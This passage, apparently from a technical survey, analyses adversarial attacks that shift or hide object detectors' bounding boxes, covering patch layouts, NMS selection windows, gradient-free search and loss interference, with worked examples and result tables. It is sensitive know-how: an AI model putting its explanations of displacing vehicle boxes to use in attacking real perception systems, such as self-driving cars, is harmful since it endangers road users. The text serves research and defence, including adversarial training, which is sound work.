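Zhu and colleagues count a location attack as successful if, at a confidence cutoff of 0.3, no box of the correct class has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the target's box. They attacked 1,454 photographs of people from COCO and 1,096 frames of cars from D²-City, a collection of dashboard videos. On the COCO images, the success rate was between 59% and 64%, with patch area limited to between 9% and 15% depending on the detector.

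They also measured how large the patches had to be, as a percentage of the object's area, when at least 95% of attacks succeeded:

| Detector | Hide a person | Move a person's box | Hide a car | Move a car's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.36 | 13.85 | 4.67 | 8.01 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.70 | 14.11 | 4.68 | 7.93 |
| SSD | 6.39 | 8.83 | 3.88 | 7.91 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.61 | 8.31 | 2.81 | 11.66 |

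Moving a box took between 1.4 and 4.1 times as much patch area as hiding the object. The location criterion is easier to meet than the hiding criterion, because a hidden object meets both. An attacker who only wanted to meet the location criterion could therefore have used a smaller patch trained with the hiding loss. The gap in patch area is largest for cars on YOLOv3, possibly in part because of the limit on how far a box's centre can move.

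Some of the attacks recorded as successes made the box disappear instead of moving it. Zhu and colleagues compared LDAP with six other patch layouts, using the same location loss for all of them. In their example photograph of the attacks on Mask R-CNN, two of the layouts, a single patch in the corner of the image and a set of seven patterns on the body, removed the person's box. LDAP and the other four layouts moved or resized the box, to IoUs between 44% and 50%. An IoU of 44% corresponds to a sideways shift of about 39% of the box's width. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they counted vanished boxes as successes, but they don't give the share, so their success rates are an upper limit on how often a box moved.

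It's even harder to tell with the drifting loss, because Sun and colleagues define success as either a changed class or an IoU below 0.5, and then report mAP and recall. They tested YOLOv4, and Faster R-CNN, FCOS and RetinaNet with two networks each, on 2,000 aerial images from each of two collections, DIOR and DOTA. On the DIOR images, mAP fell from 87–90% to 20.3–51.9%. The table shows what the location terms contributed on DIOR for the detectors with a ResNet-50 network, giving mAP and then recall, in per cent.

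| Loss | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 55.2 / 61.7 | 55.8 / 70.1 | 42.9 / 61.9 |
| With the 2018 shape loss | 50.9 / 61.5 | 52.6 / 65.3 | 42.6 / 61.8 |
| With the drifting loss | 47.8 / 55.8 | 47.0 / 61.5 | 39.6 / 58.0 |

The drifting loss beat the older shape loss on all three detectors, which fits Sun and colleagues' argument about the unreachable target. But they never tested the drifting loss without the classification term, and they took the drop in recall as a sign that the attack hid objects well. Cao and colleagues' results with pedestrians suggest that an IoU term may have only a limited effect on its own, since theirs stalled at an IoU of around 0.6.

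*To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) treats displacement as a separate task, with a "bounding box shift" attack that minimises only IoU. In this attack, a contour-shaped perturbation outperformed the competing patterns on all nine detectors tested. The method's main purpose is still to hide objects.

### Which pixels the attacks change

Three of the four coordinate losses above come from attacks that wouldn't work as stickers, because the attacker computes the perturbation for one particular image and inserts it digitally. The 2018 attack adds faint noise to the whole image. The 2019 attack uses what its title calls patches, but these are also faint. They start as three small regions per group of objects, stay at a distance from the objects, and grow during the optimisation. Sun and colleagues divide each object's box into a grid and perturb about half of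 the cells, by no more than 10 brightness levels out of 255.

The faint background patches confirm that a perturbation can spoil an object's box without touching the object, but the effect was much weaker on a network the patches weren't made for. With the full three-part loss, patches made for the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN cut that version's mAP from 62.4% to 41.9%, but cut the ResNet-50 version's only from 64.7% to 61.6%.

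LDAP is the only true patch attack of the four. It places up to ten soft-edged rectangles on the image and optimises their positions, sizes and textures in turn. It sets no hard limit on how much a pixel may change, but it penalises area and texture to favour small patches that blend in. Zhu and colleagues did this to evade software that screens images for patches. In attacks on Faster R-CNN, such software still distinguished attacked images from clean ones with 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Like the others, LDAP makes a new perturbation for each image, which took about six minutes in the hiding version. Zhu and colleagues tested it only digitally, and they compared it with methods from which they had removed the steps that handle printing and changing viewpoints. Their results show that a small patch can displace a box in a fixed image, but not whether a printed patch could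 do so when seen from a moving car.

The patch area needed to move a box depended heavily on position. A single patch in the image's corner, the layout Liu and colleagues had used, had to grow to 122.6% of the person's area on average before it moved the box in Faster R-CNN, presumably because it had to reach the person first. In Zhu and colleagues' averages, two patches one above the other needed less area than two side by side on all four detectors, for both people and cars, although they suggest that side-by-side patches have a natural advantage when the aim is a horizontal shift.

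Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found, in *Adversarial Attacks to Manipulate Target Localization of Object Detector*, that a detector's classification and localisation of an object depend on different areas of the image, which may explain such differences. This can happen even when the two outputs share a feature map, because each is computed from it with its own weights. Their attack identifies the areas that matter most for the box's position and perturbs only those. On COCO and on a dataset of their own, this made the detector place boxes abnormally.

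Such a separation would be very useful for a location attack, which has to change the box's coordinates while keeping the class. An attacker could put a patch where it affects the box most and the label least. The 2019 background attack chooses its regions by the combined gradient of all three loss terms, so it may well pick places that mainly affect the class. Xu and colleagues used local perturbations designed to be hard to notice, so the idea still needs to be tested with conspicuous patches.

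### Letting a misplaced candidate win

The second mechanism, used by *ShiftAttack* (2024), raises the scores of badly placed candidates so that NMS keeps one of them and deletes the accurate box. No box has to move, as long as a badly placed candidate outscores the accurate one. If the accurate box scores 0.92 and a candidate 40 pixels to the right scores 0.60, the attack can raise the candidate's score above 0.92, or raise it to 0.80 and lower the accurate box's score to 0.75.

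Winning isn't enough, however. NMS deletes the accurate box only if its IoU with the winner exceeds the NMS threshold T. For two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways from the other, that limits the distance:

```
s < w × (1 − T) / (1 + T)
```

For the same 100-pixel box and a suppression threshold of 0.45, the rival box deletes the accurate one only if it lies less than 37.9 pixels away. It counts as an error at an IoU threshold of 0.5 only if it lies more than 33.3 pixels away. To do both, it must lie within that 4.6-pixel range. A rival at 35 pixels does, with an IoU of 65/135, or 0.48. One at 30 pixels deletes the accurate box but still counts as a correct detection. With a rival at 40 pixels, the accurate box remains, so the detector reports a second car.

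With an NMS threshold of 0.5, the window disappears because both limits are 33.3 pixels. No sideways shift can delete the original box and also bring the IoU below 0.5. Changing the rival's size doesn't help, because the two conditions contradict each other for any pair of boxes. The attack can still move the reported box by 30 pixels in this setting, which could matter to software that estimates a car's lane, but the shift won't affect mAP at the usual threshold. With an NMS threshold of 0.7, a rival can delete the accurate box only if it is within 17.6 pixels of it.

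A distant rival can't remove the accurate box by deleting a middle box that overlaps both, because in NMS a deleted box can no longer delete others. Suppose a rival at 60 pixels scores 0.95 and one at 30 pixels scores 0.93. At a threshold of 0.45, the first deletes the second because their IoU is 0.54. The accurate box stays because its IoU with the first rival is only 0.25.

The cluster of candidates causes trouble here as well. Suppose the rival at 35 pixels wins and deletes the accurate box, but there is another candidate 10 pixels to the left of the accurate one with a score of 0.85. It lies 45 pixels from the rival, which gives an IoU of 0.38, so it survives, and the detector again reports a car very close to the true position. The window is so narrow that a candidate just 5 pixels to the far side of the accurate box would survive wherever in the window the rival sits. A detector usually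 produces several good candidates for a clearly visible object, so a clean swap by reordering alone looks hard to achieve if the IoU has to fall below 0.5.

To move the box farther, the attacker must separately suppress the accurate candidates by pushing their scores below the detector's confidence cutoff. The NMS threshold then no longer limits how far the final box can be from them. The attack is now partly a hiding attack, but it must also preserve or raise the score of an inaccurate candidate that may be only 40 pixels away. This is difficult because the same patch affects the accurate and inaccurate candidates. If it pushes them all below the cutoff, the detector no longer reports the car.

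Selection offers a way around YOLOv3's limit on centre positions. The car's centre is at pixel 208, in the cell that runs from 192 to 224. The next cell to the right covers 224 to 256, so its candidates can have centres between 16 and 48 pixels from the car's, which includes the whole window from 33.3 to 37.9. On a clean image, a candidate in that cell that responds to the car will probably put its centre as close to the car's as its cell allows, about 16 pixels away. To use that candidate, an attacker would have to raise its score and push its offset to the right. An attack can do both, and ControlLoc, an attack on the tracking of vehicles, combines the two mechanisms.

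## Detector steps that give no gradient

An attacker who wants to move a car's box would ideally take the reported box's horizontal centre as the loss and follow its gradient back to the pixels of the patch. The difficulty is that the detector makes several hard choices between the pixels and the reported box:

- It drops every candidate that scores below the cutoff.
- If it has two stages, it passes only the highest-ranked proposals to the second stage.
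- When several anchors respond to the same object, it takes the object's coordinates from the highest-scoring one.
- NMS deletes any candidate that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than a set IoU.

Each choice in these steps depends on whether one number exceeds another. A small change to the patch usually doesn't change which number is larger, so the choice stays the same.

Suppose a detector has two candidate boxes for a car. Candidate A is the car's usual 100-pixel box, centred at pixel 208, with a score of 0.80. Candidate B is the same size, lies 30 pixels to the right and scores 0.70. Their IoU is 0.54, so with an NMS threshold of 0.5 the detector keeps A and deletes B. If the attacker raises B's score to 0.79, the reported centre is still 208. At 0.81, the detector keeps B and deletes A, and the centre jumps to 238. The derivative of the reported centre with respect to B's score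 is therefore zero on either side of 0.80 and undefined at 0.80. Because the gradient is zero at both 0.70 and 0.79, it doesn't show the attacker that 0.79 is closer to the jump.

The reported centre has a useful gradient with respect to A's coordinates. As long as A wins, moving A by one pixel moves the reported box by one pixel. Backpropagation from the final output reaches only the winning candidate, so it gives no information about B.

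### Losses on the candidates

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes NMS as post-processing, a step that runs after the network. The simplest workaround is to compute the loss on the raw candidates before NMS, because their scores and coordinates all have gradients.

*Daedalus* (2019) uses this approach to break NMS itself. The attack raises the candidates' confidence so that most pass the cutoff, and it reduces their overlap so that NMS deletes few of them. It can reduce overlap by minimising the IoU of every pair of boxes, or by shrinking the boxes and pushing their centres apart. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) also includes a term that shrinks each box, to slow NMS by leaving it more boxes to compare.

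Both attacks use gradients to change the boxes' coordinates, but neither is a location attack, because the detector reports many boxes. In a location attack, the candidate boxes must still overlap enough after the move for NMS to reduce them to one.

A loss computed before NMS can improve without changing the detector's output. If A scores 0.80, raising B's score from 0.70 to 0.79 improves the loss, but the detector still reports A. Computing this loss also requires the raw candidates, which a detector that returns only its final boxes doesn't provide.

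The attacker then has to choose which candidates to include. Using only the highest-scoring one takes little compute, but the top candidate keeps changing. Suppose a step moves A to the right and also lowers its score to 0.69. B now has the highest score, so the next step acts on B, and A can drift back. Zhu and colleagues found that the damage from this instability varied widely between detectors. In the hiding version of LDAP on dashboard videos, attacking only the top candidate succeeded in 11.04% of images against Mask R-CNN, compared with 62.22% when they weighted all candidates by IoU. Against YOLOv3, the figures were 57.11% and 63.50%. LDAP also optimises the positions of its patches, so the instability may matter less for a patch in a fixed place.

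In two-stage detectors, the whole set of proposals can change from one iteration to the next. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) points out that if an attack perturbs only some proposals, the detector may then select different ones and still detect the object correctly. The method therefore attacks proposals densely. Its loss includes a regression term that shifts their centres and distorts their aspect ratios, but only to strengthen an attack on the label.

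Attacking every candidate equally avoids the changing target but wastes effort on inaccurate boxes, so LDAP weights candidates by IoU. In a location attack, if the attacker recomputes the weights at each step, a candidate that has moved half a box-width has a weight of 0.33, while one still in place has a weight close to 1. This helps the slower candidates catch up, but the attack pushes every candidate less as the whole cluster moves away.

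### Smoothing the choice

Another option is to replace a hard choice with a gradual one. Instead of taking the centre x_j of the highest-scoring candidate, the attacker can average all the centres, with weights that rise steeply with the score s_j:

```
smoothed centre = Σ_j p_j × x_j
p_j = e^(s_j / T) / Σ_k e^(s_k / T)
```

This weighting is the softmax function. The temperature T sets how closely it imitates the hard choice. For candidates A and B, with A's score fixed at 0.80, the centre comes out as follows:

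| B's score | Hard choice | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 208 | 216.1 | 208.0 |
| 0.79 | 208 | 222.3 | 216.1 |
| 0.81 | 238 | 223.7 | 229.9 |

At T = 0.1, the centre changes with B's score throughout, but the attack is optimising a position that neither candidate has and the detector would never report. At T = 0.01, the centre better matches the detector's output, but when B scores 0.70 the gradient is more than 400 times smaller than at T = 0.1. An attacker can start with a high temperature and lower it during the optimisation, but this adds another setting to tune.

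In non-maximum suppression (NMS), whether a box is deleted depends on whether its IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds a threshold and whether that higher-scoring box has itself survived. A smooth version of NMS has to approximate this whole chain, and small errors in it can change which box the real detector reports.

Zhu and colleagues applied the same idea to the patch. A rectangle with sharp edges gives no gradient for its position and size, so they made its opacity fade from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve. This let them optimise where the patches go, but the feathered borders blend with the background and would be hard to reproduce with an opaque sticker.

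### Searching without gradients

Search methods do not use derivatives. The attacker changes the image, queries the detector and keeps changes that improve a score. These methods also suit black-box attacks.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, assumed that the attacker sees only the final boxes and the score of each box's top class. They identified NMS as a main obstacle, because a slightly worse neighbour can take the place of a suppressed box. Their attack, PRFA, adds square blocks of noise near the objects and reverses the sign of the noise in half of each block. They had observed that different noise in different parts of an object tends to make the detector split it into several boxes. The attack tries up to four positions per query and keeps a change if it lowers this sum over pairs of predicted and true boxes of the same class:

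```
IoU(predicted box, true box)              if the score is at least 0.90
λ × (class score − best rival's score)    if the score is below 0.90
```

Here λ is a constant that balances the two parts. The search reduces the overlap until the detector's confidence drops below 0.90, then attacks the label instead. This abrupt switch would be awkward for gradient descent but is no problem for random search.

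Liang and colleagues attacked 100 COCO images, using at most 4,000 queries per image. The table gives mAP in per cent, before and after the attack, at two IoU thresholds.

| Detector | mAP at 0.5 | mAP at 0.75 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 72 → 42 | 57 → 19 | 3,331 |
| ATSS | 73 → 30 | 60 → 23 | 3,500 |
| YOLOv3 | 70 → 46 | 47 → 22 | 2,949 |
| FCOS | 75 → 34 | 58 → 23 | 3,395 |

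Faster R-CNN lost 42% of its mAP at the looser threshold and 67% at the stricter one, and YOLOv3 lost 34% and 53%, which suggests that many of their boxes became less accurate without disappearing. The losses for ATSS and FCOS differed much less between the two thresholds. PRFA's stated goal is an IoU below 0.5, in any direction, or a wrong label, so it isn't a location attack. Its perturbation is noise of at most 5% of the brightness range, not a visible patch.

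PatchBandit, from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, June 2026), uses a visible patch and searches for its position, pixels and size. It chooses the position by Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over how features of a position, such as its overlap with an object, affect the attack. The algorithm draws one sample from this distribution and tries the position that would be best if the sample were true.

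PatchBandit updates the pixels with natural evolution strategies (NES). It adds random noise to the patch several times, queries the detector with each version, and moves the pixel values towards those of the versions that did better. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

Averaging over noise can turn a sudden jump in the detector's output into a gradual change. Suppose the noise gives the gap between A's and B's scores a standard deviation of 0.05. When B's score is 0.70, B outscores A about 2.3% of the time. At 0.79, it does so about 42% of the time, so the average reported centre rises from 208.7 to 220.6, which NES can use to estimate a gradient. This can take many queries. At 2.3%, there is a 63% chance that B never outscores A in 20 queries, in which case the attacker learns nothing about B.

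The number of pixels matters too. When Liang and colleagues applied NES to whole images with 4,000 queries, the mAP of Faster R-CNN, averaged over IoU thresholds, fell only from 51% to 49%. PatchBandit has far fewer pixels to optimise and no tight limit on how much it can change each one.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the highest score for the image's original top class fell by at least 0.25 and ended no higher than 0.10. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.32% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, and 0.92% for Faster R-CNN.

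The query counts are less clear, because one table gives a median of 1,079 queries for YOLOv5 while another table and the text give 49. For Faster R-CNN, the two tables give 177 and 8. Both pairs differ by a factor of about 22, so the smaller figures may count optimisation steps of about 22 queries each. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the figure of 49 to claim that their attack needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier one, which took about 110,000. With 1,079, the reduction would be about a hundredfold.

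PatchBandit's reward is the fall in the top class's confidence, taken from the highest-scoring box of that class anywhere in the image, so moving a box without lowering its score would earn nothing. Boxes may still have moved in a small test with a printed patch on bottles. Two of the four conditions produced the wrong label. The other two, with bottles not used to make the patch, each produced a "bottle" box that MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe as wrong, one with a confidence of 0.81. They don't report how far either box was from the bottle, so this is at most a hint that a printed patch can displace a box by accident.

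ColorFD (Guo et al., August 2026) simplifies the search by using four plain-coloured squares on each aircraft in an aerial image. It searches by differential evolution, which keeps a population of possible layouts, creates new ones by adding scaled differences between existing ones, and retains those that score better. To narrow the search, ColorFD can first slide coloured squares over each aircraft and record how much the detector's confidence changes at each position.

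Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 407 aircraft in 100 images, with at most 100 rounds of evolution. The initial probing raised the success rate from 71.50% to 78.87% for YOLOv3u and from 70.76% to 79.61% for YOLOv5u, both newer versions of YOLO detectors, but lowered it from 95.09% to 88.21% for Faster R-CNN. Guo and colleagues suggest that probing hurt the attack on Faster R-CNN because final scores don't reliably reflect what happens in the hidden proposal stage. They show the total number of queries only in a graph.

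The better of two white-box patch attacks in the same comparison reached 77.15%, 77.64% and 94.84%. The lack of gradients therefore did not greatly weaken the attack, at least for hiding objects. In a physical test with paper squares on four model aircraft and a fixed camera, YOLOv5u missed every patched aircraft.

ColorFD's objective, however, is nearly useless for moving a box. For each aircraft, the search minimises the highest score among "aircraft" boxes with an IoU of at least 0.3 with the true box. A box with an IoU of 0.95 and one with an IoU of 0.35 count the same if their scores are equal. Moving a box sideways therefore doesn't lower the objective until the box has shifted by about 54% of its width, when the objective suddenly falls to zero, as if the box had vanished. The search doesn't use derivatives, but the objective still doesn't rank a 40% shift above no shift.

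None of the three attacks is designed to put a box in a chosen place. In principle, they would be simple to adapt, because the attacker could reward the signed displacement of the reported box. This would give useful feedback whenever the winning candidate moves, but none when a competing candidate's score rises from 0.70 to 0.79, because a detector that returns only its final boxes doesn't output that candidate.

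### Do the hard choices explain the difficulty?

A candidate's raw coordinates are differentiable, and hiding attacks have to deal with the same NMS as location attacks. So the fact that the detector isn't differentiable from end to end doesn't by itself explain why location attacks are hard.

Faster R-CNN's box loss supplies plenty of gradient, as one of Liang and colleagues' comparisons shows. Two white-box methods that attack this loss cut the detector's mAP from 51% to 1% and 2%, while PRFA's random search left it at 21%. The figures don't measure where the predicted boxes went.

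The comparison with hiding attacks is weaker, because NMS can't interfere with hiding. The highest-scoring "car" candidate in an image always survives NMS, so the highest "car" score is the same before and after it. An attacker can therefore lower that score without modelling NMS. Once every candidate is below the cutoff, there are none left for NMS to select.

A location attack that works by selection succeeds only if the detector keeps an inaccurate candidate and discards all the accurate ones. For A and B, with a cutoff of 0.25, hiding the car requires both scores to fall below 0.25. Reporting the car at B's position requires B's score to stay above 0.25 and A's score to fall below B's.

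Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *ControlLoc*, an attack on self-driving cars that has to erase a vehicle's original box and create one of similar shape slightly to the side. They consider controlling position and shape harder than changing confidence or class scores alone. Their method first filters out irrelevant candidates, then uses one loss to control which boxes appear and another to control the new box's shape and position. They attribute the limited success of an earlier attack with the same goal to its failure to optimise the necessary losses simultaneously. This problem of combining objectives would remain even if every detector step had a gradient.

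If the attacker instead moves all the candidates by the same amount without changing their scores, the overlaps between them don't change either, so NMS keeps the same candidate as before and outputs it in its new place. However, it is hard to make one patch move many boxes together without lowering their scores.

Zhu and colleagues' results also count against a purely mathematical explanation. Both versions of LDAP take their gradients from candidates before NMS, on the same detectors and with the same weighting, so missing gradients can't explain why moving a box took a larger patch than hiding the object. The hard choices do put location attacks at a disadvantage, but mostly because a simple loss on the raw scores exactly matches the goal of hiding, while a loss on raw coordinates only approximates the goal of moving the reported box.

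### Detectors without NMS

DETR and similar detectors avoid part of the problem because they return each output slot's box directly if its class score is high enough. An attacker could follow the gradient of a single slot's box centre without also having to move a cluster of near-duplicate boxes.

Attacking DETR still involves some discrete choices. The score cutoff still applies, and if the attacker reuses DETR's training loss, the algorithm that pairs objects with slots may change its pairing from one step to the next. The slots also influence one another. If the box from the slot that usually detects the car moves away, another slot might start predicting a box at the car's true position, much as a box removed by NMS can reappear when the winning box no longer suppresses it.

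In 2025, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues tested an attack called AFOG on 12 transformer-based detectors in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. AFOG is a white-box attack that adds faint noise to the whole image over ten gradient steps, changing pixels by at most about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Its loss adds a box term and a class term. The attack also learns a map that strengthens the noise at some pixels and weakens it at others. Yahn and colleagues also tested two variants, one designed to make objects vanish and one to fabricate them. The table shows mAP on COCO, in per cent, for four of the detectors.

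| Detector | No attack | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Removing NMS doesn't make a detector safe, but it's less clear whether having NMS helps. DETA, which brings NMS back into a transformer-based detector, kept the highest mAP under the general attack. But Yahn and colleagues didn't test DETA with and without NMS, and the vanishing variant cut its mAP to 3.7%. On a different dataset, the general attack reduced the mAP of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which both use NMS, to between 2% and 3%. Any protection that NMS gave DETA was therefore specific to that model or to the general attack's loss.

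The vanishing variant lowered mAP more than general AFOG on 11 of the 12 detectors, although it aims almost entirely at the scores, while general AFOG also attacks the coordinates. The vanishing variant uses an empty list of objects as its target, so there are no true boxes to compare with the predictions, and the box term should contribute little or nothing.

AFOG doesn't show whether boxes are easier to move without NMS, because Yahn and colleagues count either an IoU below 0.5 or a wrong class as success and report only mAP. In the most common failure they found, the attack left the image's main subject intact. In one example, the noise concentrated on a distant person and produced many false detections there. To test location directly, an experimenter could optimise the displacement of one slot's box while holding its class score steady, then check whether any other slot predicts a box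 at the original position.

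## How location and classification objectives interfere

An attacker who wants to move a box while keeping its class score steady has to optimize the same pixels for two objectives. Attackers usually add the two losses, which also adds their gradients, and the summed gradient can be a poor direction for either objective.

### Adding two gradients

Suppose a patch has only two adjustable pixels, and a car's predicted box moves right fastest when the pixels change in the direction (1, 0), which brightens the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged. The car's score rises fastest in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. Both gradients have length 1, so a small step along either one increases the corresponding objective by one unit per unit of step length.

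The sum of the two gradients is (0.2, 0.6). A step in that direction gains only 0.32 units each of displacement and score. For two gradients of equal length at an angle θ, a step along their sum improves each objective at cos(θ/2) times its best rate, which is 71% at a right angle, 32% at the 143° of this example, and zero at 180°.

If one gradient is much longer than the other, it can dominate their sum even when the two don't conflict. When the location gradient is (1, 0) and the score gradient is ten times as long, (−8, 6), the sum is (−7, 6). A unit step along it raises the score at almost its best rate but moves the box 0.76 units to the left, which is the wrong way. When the location gradient is (1, 0) and the score gradient is (0, 10), the two are at right angles, yet displacement still improves at only 10% of its best rate. Many attacks rescale the combined gradient to a fixed length,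 but that doesn't help, because the addition has already set the proportions. Sun and colleagues criticized the 2018 shape loss for this kind of domination.

Rescaling each gradient before adding them stops one from dominating the sum, but the two can still conflict. An attacker who only needs to hold the score steady does better to remove the part of the displacement gradient that lies along the score gradient. In the first example, this leaves the direction (0.6, 0.8). A small step along it moves the box 0.6 units to the right and leaves the score unchanged.

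### Comparing the gradients of a real detector

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, computed the gradients of a detector's classification and localisation losses with respect to the image, then plotted each element of one gradient against the same element of the other. The points did not follow the diagonal line that identical gradients would produce, and the two gradients covered different ranges of values.

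They also attacked one loss or the other from many random starting points near one clean image. In a t-SNE map, which places similar items near each other, the attacked images formed two partly overlapping groups. So the gradients share some directions but are not aligned. Both comparisons are visual, and neither gives the angle between the gradients, which determines how much progress an attack loses by summing the two losses.

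In another test, Zhang and Wang took a single attack step on either the classification loss or the localisation loss, then examined only the pre-NMS candidates whose anchors overlapped a real object well. Either attack lowered both the classification accuracy and the boxes' average IoU with the true boxes.

A general attack can follow both of Zhang and Wang's gradients, because both point towards more error. A location attack needs more error in the box but no more in the class, so it has to reverse the class gradient. If the two gradients are 60° apart, a general attack that combines them raises each loss at 87% of its maximum rate. Reversing the class gradient puts them 120° apart, and each objective then progresses at only 50% of its maximum rate. The "misaligned" gradients that hamper general attacks could therefore make a location attack easier.

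Zhang and Wang mainly wanted to defend detectors against attacks. They used adversarial training, which means training the detector on attacked images, with noise of at most 8 brightness levels out of 256. Their detector was SSD, a one-stage design, and the table gives its mAP in per cent on the 20-class PASCAL VOC benchmark.

| Images used in training | No attack | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss |
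|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Attacked through class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Attacked through box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Attacked through the sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| The more damaging of the two single-loss attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on class-loss attacks protected the detector against box-loss attacks better than training on box-loss attacks did. Zhang and Wang recommend the method in the last row, which makes two attacked versions of each image and keeps the one with the higher total loss.

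They attribute the poor results from training on the sum to conflict between the gradients. That may be right, but the sum isn't a weak attack on the total loss. In the two-pixel example, a step along the sum of the gradients raises the total by 0.63, while a step along either gradient alone raises it by 0.2. For small steps, the conflict reduces the gain on each objective but not on the total. The training results are therefore weak evidence about whether a combined loss makes a worse attack.

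Later work on adversarial training found similar problems with summing the location and classification losses. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that training with attacks on the total loss did about as well as, or worse than, training with attacks on the classification loss alone. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) caps each loss so that none can dominate. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to imitate a hidden trigger that changes or removes an object's label, and it drops the box loss because including it would disturb localisation needlessly.

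### Which loss does more damage?

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, repeated the two single-loss attacks on SSD and found the opposite order, with the class-loss attack doing slightly more damage. Their network lacked the batch-normalisation layers that Zhang and Wang had kept, which may have affected the result. But mAP was below 5% under every one of these attacks, so they had little room to differ.

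SSD, which takes 300-pixel images, is now an old design. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports single-loss attacks on Faster R-CNN and on Oriented R-CNN, a detector that draws rotated boxes around objects in aerial images. The table gives the results from all three papers as mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, under noise spread over the whole image.

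| Paper | Detector and images | No attack | Class loss only | Box loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | SSD, PASCAL VOC | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | SSD, PASCAL VOC | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | SSD, COCO | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 51.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Oriented R-CNN, DOTA | 83.3 | 14.3 | 10.0 |

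The box loss also lowered accuracy more than the class loss when Li, Xu and colleagues computed the noise on Faster R-CNN and tested it on four other detectors. On ATSS, mAP fell from 54.0% to 17.8% with the box loss and to 29.5% with the class loss, but on two of the four detectors the difference was less than 3 points. Attacking the scores seems to work better on newer, transformer-based detectors. Yahn and colleagues' vanishing variant, which attacks mostly the scores, usually did more damage than their combined attack, so neither objective seems to be more effective in general.

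Dong and colleagues argue that classification is more fragile than localisation. When they attacked each loss, the classification loss rose much more than the localisation loss. But the classification loss is a log-probability and the localisation loss is an error in coordinates, so comparing the two increases doesn't show which output changed more. Their example pictures are better evidence, because they show boxes deviating less than labels in detectors trained to resist attacks.

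Dong and colleagues set out to resolve a different "conflict", between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. Their detector, RobustDet, adjusts its filters according to whether an image looks attacked. Its best version on PASCAL VOC scored 74.8% on clean images, 45.9% under the class-loss attack and 49.1% under the box-loss attack. Most of the drop in clean-image accuracy in Zhang and Wang's detector was therefore avoidable without changing how the two task losses interact.

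### Giving every term the same goal

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) hypothesizes that the more loss terms an attack has, the less likely one perturbation is to change them all in the desired direction. Attacks on recent detectors still add terms. For instance, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) attacks DETR with two box terms in addition to class terms from several of the network's layers.

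Li, Xu and colleagues accept that misaligned objectives obstruct each other, and their attack, LGP, is meant to align them. For each object, it picks five candidates by IoU and five by score on the clean image, then follows the closest matches to those ten as the image changes. It then minimises three terms for each candidate:

```
shape term    = d(w, ζ × w) + d(h, ζ × h)
location term = IoU(box, true box) − d(centre, true centre)
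class term    = −(output for "background")
```

The function d is a smoothed distance. The factor ζ is 0.1 on COCO, where the attack shrinks boxes, and 3 on the aerial images, where it enlarges them. All three terms are meant to hide the object by making its candidates look like background in shape, position and class.

Li, Xu and colleagues added the terms one at a time. The table gives mAP in per cent, followed by a slash and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the attacked images differ from the clean ones.

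| Terms | Faster R-CNN | Oriented R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 10.2 / 0.618 | 21.6 / 0.104 |
| Class and shape | 4.4 / 1.16 | 10.9 / 0.183 |
| Class, shape and location | 2.4 / 1.20 | 10.5 / 0.184 |

The box terms did not interfere with the class term, but some of the gain from the shape term may come from stronger noise. LGP has no hard limit on the noise. It balances the attack loss against a penalty for changing the image, so an extra attack term shifts the balance towards more noise. FID nearly doubled when the shape term was added. The location term added almost no distortion but still cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by nearly half, although it barely affected Oriented R-CNN.

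This experiment doesn't test the explanation based on a shared goal. Testing it would require a comparison with three terms of similar strength but conflicting goals. Li, Xu and colleagues do report that LGP's gradients conflict less in a t-SNE plot than those of the 2018 attack on region proposals, but this is again visual evidence.

A location attack can't adopt LGP's goal, because the class term would erase the label the attack needs to keep. The nearest equivalent would be a target such as "car, 50 pixels to the right", with the class and box terms both describing the same detection. Detectors learn to produce a class and a box together, so the two gradients might agree better under such a target, but this is an open question.

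### Can one output rescue the other?

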